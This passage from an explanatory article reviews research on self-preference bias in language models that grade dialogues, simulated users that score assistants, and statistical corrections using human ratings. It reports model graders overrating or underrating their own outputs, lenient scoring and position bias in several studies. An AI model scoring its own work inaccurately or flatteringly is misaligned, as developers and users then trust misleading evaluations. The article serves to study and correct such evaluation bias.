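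Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. GPT-4 was 17.8 points less likely to choose its own poor summary than another model's on CNN/DailyMail, and 22.8 points less likely on XSUM. GPT-3.5 was also less likely to choose its own on both datasets. The GPT-4 figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 is another OpenAI model, so I would not conclude that GPT-4 disliked its own writing. But the results remove much of the support for the best-known early evidence of self-preference.

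### Models that underrate themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 questions, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then chose between its own answer and a similarly scored one, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. The bias is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer, minus the share in which it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

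| Model | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | 0.181 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly underrated them, and three showed no clear bias. DeepSeek-R1's result is more extreme than its bias of −0.097 suggests. It rarely made the same choice in both orders, so its bias could not have fallen below −0.105.

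The method depends on GPT-5 and Gemini being right that the answers are equally good, but the two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.658. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, with an emphasis on hard cases, and their groups matched the automatic pairing 79.8% of the time. Claude may therefore have seemed modest in some cases because it correctly judged the other answer to be better.

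Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program can check the answer, such as an instruction to avoid commas. Their measure is a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

The ratio is the share of its own failures that a grader passes, divided by the share of other models' failures that it passes. A grader that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. If it passes 30% of both, it is lenient, but its ratio is 1.

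GPT-5's ratio was 20 on programming tasks, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio was probably so high because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the program will misunderstand it again when checking the result. On instructions like the one about commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so it may have had no self-preference. On medical conversations, where a panel of five models supplied the reference verdicts, its ratio was 1.54, and it overrated its own performance by about 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 on programming but 0.93 on the medical conversations, and Llama 4 Maverick's medical ratio was 0.71.

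Self-preference doesn't seem to be a fixed property of a model. Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own answers on Roytburg and colleagues' multiple-choice questions but underrated them in Yang and colleagues' test. A developer therefore can't take a model's self-preference from one study and subtract it from scores on a different task.

### What happens when a model knows which text is its own

In most of these experiments, the grader was not told who had written the text, but a simulated user that scores a conversation while still in role can distinguish its own lines from the assistant's.

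Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied the effect of this knowledge. To rule out differences in writing style, they had ten recent models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so no model wrote any text. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

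Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for selection quality and grader strictness and leaving out two graders that gave almost everything the same scores. This fits the familiarity explanation, since there was no wording for the models to find familiar.

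The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5. All ten graders gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The actual source of a selection made almost no difference to its score.

If dialogues work the same way, a simulated user may be too strict with an assistant, even one that runs on the same model. In the restaurant experiment, the prompt described the assistant to GPT-4 as a chatbot, which is close to the "another language model" label. However, the definitions of flexibility and accuracy referred to what "you" and "we" had achieved. If GPT-4 received that wording, it may have treated those criteria as partly about its own work and scored them more generously.

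### Evidence from conversations

There is much less evidence on self-preference in conversations than in single texts. Dou and colleagues checked for it when they chose a grader for their tutoring and writing conversations. They compared the average scores that five candidate graders gave each assistant and found no sign of self-preference in any grader. For tutoring, GPT-4o gave the GPT-4o assistant the highest score, but so did three of the other graders and the people who had used the assistants, who gave it an average of 8.41 out of 10.

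This check would detect strong favouritism, but it could miss an effect as small as the one in *Play Favorites*. On a ten-point scale, 0.02 of the range is about 0.2 points, which could easily change the ranking of writing assistants that people liked almost equally. Dou and colleagues also ran the check on conversations with real people, so the graders had written at most the assistant's half of each conversation.

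In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), the grader questions another model, asks follow-up questions and then scores the answers. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B each played both roles, and only Llama-3.1-70B gave itself noticeably higher scores. The researchers looked only for obvious effects because they had no separate estimate of quality to compare the scores with.

*GAUGE* found a larger effect. On a seven-point scale, the Claude grader favoured Claude assistants by 0.75 points more than the GPT grader did. Without a gold standard, this could mean that the Claude grader overrated Claude assistants, that the GPT grader underrated them, or both.

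Most of the studies of single texts had models choose between two answers. A simulated user normally scores one conversation at a time, so these studies may exaggerate the problem for self-scoring. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when models compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. They suggest that models can identify their own answers more easily in a direct comparison.

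A simulated user has also written half of the conversation it grades. If graders favour predictable text, its own lines could raise the score of any assistant it talks to. The grader would seem lenient, but this wouldn't affect comparisons between assistants as long as the simulated user wrote about the same amount each time. However, a model's own lines don't necessarily raise its scores. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a model wrote 345 survey responses, each meant to express a particular rating, and then estimated the ratings from the text. Its estimates were 0.23 points too low on average. A simulated user that rereads its own polite replies might likewise underestimate how satisfied it had made the customer sound.

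An assistant might also do better with a simulated user that runs on the same model. If the simulated user makes a vague request, an assistant based on that model may be more likely to guess what it means. The conversation would then really go better, so a gold standard based on the transcript would confirm the high score, but real customers would not get the same benefit. None of these measures of self-preference would detect this.

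### The restaurant scores

GPT-4 wrote the assistant's lines both with and without the controller. In the regression from *Play Favorites*, both scores therefore include the same *γ*, which disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

(*β* × quality with controller + *γ*) − (*β* × quality without controller + *γ*) = *β* × difference in quality

A uniform preference for GPT-4's text therefore can't explain why the system with the controller scored higher. Like leniency, it would more likely have narrowed the gap in scores.

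However, the preference may not have affected both systems equally. With the controller, the assistant followed instructions that the simulated user never saw, so its questions were probably a little less predictable to GPT-4 as the grader than those GPT-4 would naturally ask. If predictability raises scores, this would have favoured GPT-4 without the controller and made the controller look slightly worse than it was. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be negligible.

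Self-preference could still have raised the scores themselves, such as the 4.7 for satisfaction. Human ratings of the same dialogues could show that GPT-4's scores were too high, but not whether GPT-4 overrates all assistants or only its own, because the experiment includes no assistant that uses another model.

The problem would be much more serious if Sato and colleagues had compared GPT-4 with another company's model. Only one of the two scores would then include *γ*, so all of it would appear as a difference between the assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, the effect in *Play Favorites* would be about 0.1 points, and GPT-5's 4 points on medical conversations would be about 0.16. If the 0.75 points in *GAUGE* were entirely due to one grader's preference for its own family, they would equal 0.5 points on this scale, which is as large as the controller's lead in satisfaction. Running more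 dialogues would not reduce this effect.

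## How to check and correct self-given scores

Some of these errors disappear if a different model does each job. Others cancel out if a developer compares systems' scores instead of relying on the absolute values. Correcting the rest takes human ratings.

### Different models for different jobs

A grader that runs on a different model from the assistant can't favour its own answers. If the simulated user runs on a third model, the grader isn't scoring user turns it wrote either. The three models should come from different families, since graders sometimes favour related models too. But using separate models doesn't make the grader less lenient or the simulated user more realistic.

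*Enjoy Your Talk* sets this rule but has Gemini 3.1 Pro both play the user and grade. As a check, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro regrade 46 of the dialogues, about four for each of 11 combinations of an assistant and a set of user descriptions. The table shows how the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Score | Average change | Largest fall in a combination | Largest rise in a combination |
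|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −11.2 | −61.0 | +31.0 |
| Fit with the user's persona | −13.2 | −36.8 | None |
| Human-likeness | −12.0 | −36.4 | +7.0 |
| Satisfaction | −1.8 | −8.3 | None |

The researchers conclude that DeepSeek is stricter but ranks the assistants in the same order, which is hard to believe for empathy. Five of the combinations share one set of user descriptions, and in the full results Gemini gave those five assistants empathy scores between 69.0 and 73.8. Changing the grader shifted their scores by between −61.0 and +9.8, which would reorder them unless the 46 dialogues were very unusual. Much of this shift may be noise, but that would make the check too noisy to establish that the ranking is stable.

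Satisfaction seems more reliable, since it didn't change in eight of the 11 combinations. But on one of the two sets of user descriptions, 16 of the 17 assistants had satisfaction scores between 79.6 and 93.4. Two graders that give nearly everything a high score will agree even if neither can tell good dialogues from very good ones.

The check shows no sign that Gemini had favoured models from its own family. Both Gemini assistants scored higher for empathy when DeepSeek graded them, while most of the other assistants scored lower.

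In *Development of an Evaluation System for a Fan-Engagement Chat Application*, Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) changed the simulated user but kept the same grader. They tested five chatbots from a Japanese app in which fans talk to imitations of idols and streamers. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded one dialogue per chatbot on six criteria, each from 1 to 5. When Gemini also played the fan, 27 of the 30 scores were 5 and the other three were 4. When a very small model trained on real fans' messages played the fan, the average score fell from 4.9 to 3.8.

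The lower scores weren't more accurate, because the small model often wrote nonsense and the conversations broke down. Performers had set up four of the chatbots themselves, and these were popular. The researchers had created the fifth automatically for the test and expected it to be worse, but with the small model playing the fan, it scored 5 on every criterion, the best result. Separating the jobs is therefore useful only if the new simulated user can play a customer competently.

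### Panels of graders

A developer can also average the scores of several graders, which reduces the effect of self-preference. If one of three graders adds 0.3 points to its own assistant's score, the average rises by 0.1. Averaging also reduces errors specific to one model, which is probably why a group of open models matched people's rankings of the Topical-Chat replies better than one of its members did alone.

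Excluding each grader from scoring its own assistant would eliminate self-preference, but a different panel would then score each assistant. If the Claude grader is the most lenient, every assistant except Claude benefits from its scores. The developer would have to adjust for how strict each grader is before comparing the assistants.

A panel of models can't remove an error that all its members make. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured the size of such errors in simulated survey answers, not in ratings of dialogues. Six models answered 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share choosing each answer with real survey results. All six models shared 58% of the error variance. Averaging their results removes the other 42%, but this lowers the typical error by only about 24%, because the typical error is the square root of the variance (√0.58 ≈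 0.76).

Agreement between models can't reveal a shared error. If all six models overestimate the same answer by ten percentage points, they agree perfectly. Zerhoudi estimated the shared error for each answer from seven countries and subtracted it from every model's estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the models disagreed exactly as much as before.

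Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding what people should check first. Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement to people. Among the remaining comparisons for which the data allowed a verdict, the share with an error of more than ten points fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. More than half still had errors that large, so agreement between the models was not a good reason to trust the remaining results.

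### Comparing systems instead of reading the scores

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant only needs the difference between their scores, so any bias that raises both scores equally cancels out.

In Zerhoudi's study, 65% of the shared error, or about 38% of the total error variance, was constant across countries, so it cancelled when he compared two countries. But the average error fell only from 0.199 for single countries to 0.166 for differences between countries, because the part of the error that varies between countries doesn't cancel. A difference contains that part twice, once for each country. It was 21% of the total variance, so for the average of the six models, the error variance went from 58% of the total to about 42% (2 × 21%). This lowers the typical error by 15%, close to the 17% Zerhoudi measured. In general, a difference is more accurate than the separate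 scores only if the constant part of the error is larger than the varying part.

The same reasoning applies to assistants as to countries, but the proportions could be very different. Zerhoudi warns that researchers must test whether a simulator's bias is similar across dialogue systems.

A small pilot in *Enjoy Your Talk* suggests that a grader's bias may vary by assistant and over the course of a conversation. Five people rated 59 turns by nine assistants, and Gemini's average scores were 5.4 to 9.0 points higher than theirs, depending on the criterion. For empathy, the average gap was 7.8 points, but it was about 16 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap also grew from 3.6 points early in the conversation to 10.0 later. If other graders behave like this, an assistant that asks more questions could score higher just because its conversations are longer. The raters could see Gemini's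 scores while they worked, which probably pulled their ratings closer to Gemini's, so the real gaps may be larger.

Ceiling effects don't cancel either. In Fujita and colleagues' test with Gemini as the fan, three of the five chatbots had the same total score and the other two scored one point higher, so the scores barely distinguished them. Self-preference cancels only if it raises both scores equally, for example because both assistants run on the grader's model.

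Another way to compare systems is to have the simulated user talk to all of them and then rank them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues tested this in *PRISM-X* (2026) with 530 people, who each talked to four assistants based on Llama models. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile that person had written two years earlier, and talked to the same assistants. Its overall ranking matched the people's, and its estimates of the assistants' popularity correlated at 0.98 with the human results. This is encouraging, though the test covered only four assistants.

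GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It chose the person's favourite assistant in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. People aren't perfectly consistent themselves, and ranked their highest-rated assistant first in 68.8% of cases. GPT-4o also ranked the first-listed assistant best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed only 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias largely averaged out in the overall ranking. A developer who always listed the new version first would probably see it win whether or not it was better.

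### Correcting the average with human ratings

Comparisons can't tell a developer whether an assistant is good enough to release. For that, people can rate a small random sample of the dialogues, and the developer can use the sample to correct the model's average:

corrected average = model's average + average of (human score − model's score) in the sample

Suppose the model gives 500 dialogues an average score of 4.6. People and the model then both score another 50 dialogues from the same source, and the people's scores average 0.7 points lower than the model's. The corrected average for the 500 dialogues is 4.6 − 0.7 = 3.9.

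*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the general method. Chen, Lu and colleagues apply it to model graders in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and prove that the corrected average is unbiased however bad the grader is. If the grader overrates dialogues by *b*, its average score is too high by *b*, and the correction is expected to be −*b*. This holds only if people rate a random sample of the dialogues. If they rate only the ones that the model scored lowest, the difference between human and model scores in the sample won't match the difference in the rest.

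The variance of the corrected average is

*s*²(model) / *N* + *s*²(difference) / *n*

where *N* is the number of dialogues that only the model scored, *n* is the number that people also rated, and each *s* is a standard deviation. With 500 model scores, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how closely the model's scores follow people's from dialogue to dialogue.

The table shows the standard error of the corrected average in the example, assuming standard deviations of 1.0 for people's ratings and 0.7 for the model's. The correlations are roughly those that earlier studies found for people who use an assistant and for people who only read the dialogues.

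| What people do | Correlation with the model | Human ratings alone | Corrected average | Corrected average with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold their own conversations on the same 50 tasks | 0.36 | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.133 |
| Read 50 simulated dialogues | 0.85 | 0.141 | 0.084 | 0.083 |

If people read the dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected average runs from 3.74 to 4.06. Without the correction, the interval would be narrower (4.54 to 4.66) but wrong.

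If people hold their own conversations, the corrected average is slightly less precise than the average of their 50 ratings alone, because the model's scores vary so much for unrelated reasons that subtracting them adds more noise than it removes. With many model scores, the correction improves precision only if the correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings is greater than half the ratio of their standard deviations, here 0.7/(2 × 1.0) = 0.35.

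*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight, *λ*, that the developer can tune:

corrected average = people's average in the sample + *λ* × (model's average in the 500 − model's average in the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original correction, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the model's scores. The best *λ* for the first row of the table is about 0.47. Even at that value, 500 model scores add only as much precision as about seven more human ratings would.

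### Correcting the grader but not the customer

Having people rate simulated dialogues can correct for a lenient grader, but not for a simulated user who behaves differently from a real one. Suppose a simulated customer gives all his details in one polite message and soon gets a good recommendation. A reader may reasonably give that conversation a 4. A real customer who typed three words at a time might have had a worse conversation and given it a 3. The corrected average would accurately estimate readers' ratings of conversations with simulated customers, but the restaurant wants to know about conversations with real ones.

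Correcting both errors requires people to talk to the assistant themselves. The model's scores also add least in this case, so there doesn't seem to be an easy way around the problem. Realistic user profiles or a trained simulated user could help by raising the correlation. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same correction to simulated survey respondents, using answers from real respondents, which human ratings of the simulated answers couldn't replace.

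Researchers also used human ratings to choose a grader for *DialFork* (2026), a set of tests for procedural errors by conversational agents. People judged 428 conversations from five of its 24 tasks. The researchers compared the verdicts of 13 models with these judgements and chose one model to grade every dialogue in all 24 tasks. They use its verdicts as an extra check, not as a second ground truth. This seems wise, because the human judgements can't be used to tell whether the grader is more lenient on the other 19 tasks.

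### Does the correction work in practice?

For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the assistant identified a need, there is an alternative correction that uses the grader's error rates:

true share of good answers = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the share of answers that the grader approves, *q*₁ is the share of good answers that it approves, and *q*₀ is the share of bad answers that it rejects. People have to label a sample to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁. The lenient grader in the example based on Jain and colleagues' study approves 96% of good answers and rejects 25% of bad ones, which makes the divisor 0.21. If such a grader approves 94.4% of an assistant's answers, the true share of good answers is about 92%. But dividing by 0.21 magnifies errors, so if *p* is off by one percentage point, the result is off by nearly five.

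*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on six chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The researchers used human votes on 10% of the answer pairs to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on the rest. This brought the average error in each chatbot's win rate close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish similar chatbots. Lee and colleagues also compared seven graders and found that using the same number of human votes alone would have been more precise in every case. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

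Lee and colleagues' method works even if the human-rated sample has a different share of good answers from the rest, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. The correction based on average differences is generally biased when the shares differ. But Chen and colleagues found that correction more precise when the sample is random, so it is probably the better choice for a developer who can draw the sample at random from the dialogues under test.

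### A separate sample for each assistant

A correction based on people's ratings of one assistant's dialogues can fail badly when applied to other assistants. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this using exam questions with known answers. The table shows how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

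| Subject | True difference | Raw grades | One shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

Gemma was better at biology, but Qwen got higher raw grades, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The grader was far worse at judging Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. The divisor, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is 0 when the grader does no better than chance, and it was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma.

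The shared correction uses the error-rate formula, and the separate corrections use *PPI++*. Separate samples alone were not enough, because with the error-rate formula they gave a biology interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Even *PPI++* overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends weakening the conclusion when a grader is this poor, instead of looking for the correction that gives the most convenient result.

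Daynauth and colleagues' SLMEval method corrects a grader's comparisons between systems. It estimates a weight for each system from a sample of human preferences, then multiplies the grader's scores by these weights. If system A has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 8, and system B has a weight of 0.4 and a score of 9, A wins because 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. This can reverse a grader's mistakes, but if most scores are close together, the human preferences decide nearly every comparison.

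A developer may also want to collect human ratings for the closest comparisons, choosing them as results come in. Ordinary corrections assume that earlier results don't influence which comparisons people rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides a correction for rankings that doesn't need this assumption.

### How many dialogues?

The number of dialogues needed for each system is about

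2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *d* is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d*.

With the standard deviation of 0.7 assumed earlier for the restaurant scores, detecting a difference of 0.3 points requires 86 dialogues per system (2 × 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.09 ≈ 85.4, rounded up). Detecting a difference of 0.5 requires 31 per system, and a difference of 0.1 requires about 770.

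Testing both systems with the same customers helps because some customers are easier to please than others. If the two systems' scores for the same customer have a correlation of 0.3, about 60 customers are enough to detect a score difference of 0.3, compared with 86 per system when each system gets different customers. Testing four criteria makes a false alarm more likely. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the criteria corrects for this, but raises the number needed with different customers from 86 to 122 per system.

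### The restaurant experiment, redesigned

A new version of Sato and colleagues' experiment could run as follows:

1. Write 130 customer descriptions based on real customers, each with a budget, location, group size and dietary needs. Plan one contradiction in half of them.
2. Test the assistant with the controller, without it, and with the controller's advice in a single prompt. Add a deliberately poor assistant to check that the grader can give low scores.
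3. Have a model from another company play every customer with every assistant. Keep the descriptions hidden from the assistants.
4. Check accuracy and contradiction against the descriptions. Have a model from a third company score satisfaction and flexibility in separate prompts that define each point on the scale.
5. Repeat 30 of the customers with a different simulated user and a different grader, and report any change in the ranking.
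6. Have people hold 50 conversations with each of the three main assistants, using the same descriptions, and rate their own satisfaction. Correct each assistant's average separately.
7. Publish the prompts, the individual scores and a confidence interval for every difference, before and after correction.

Under the assumptions above, 50 human conversations per assistant are enough to detect a difference in satisfaction of slightly more than half a point, about the size of the controller's original lead. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take roughly 170 per assistant. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, all the simulated dialogues would cost at most about $110 and the 150 human conversations between $800 and $975.
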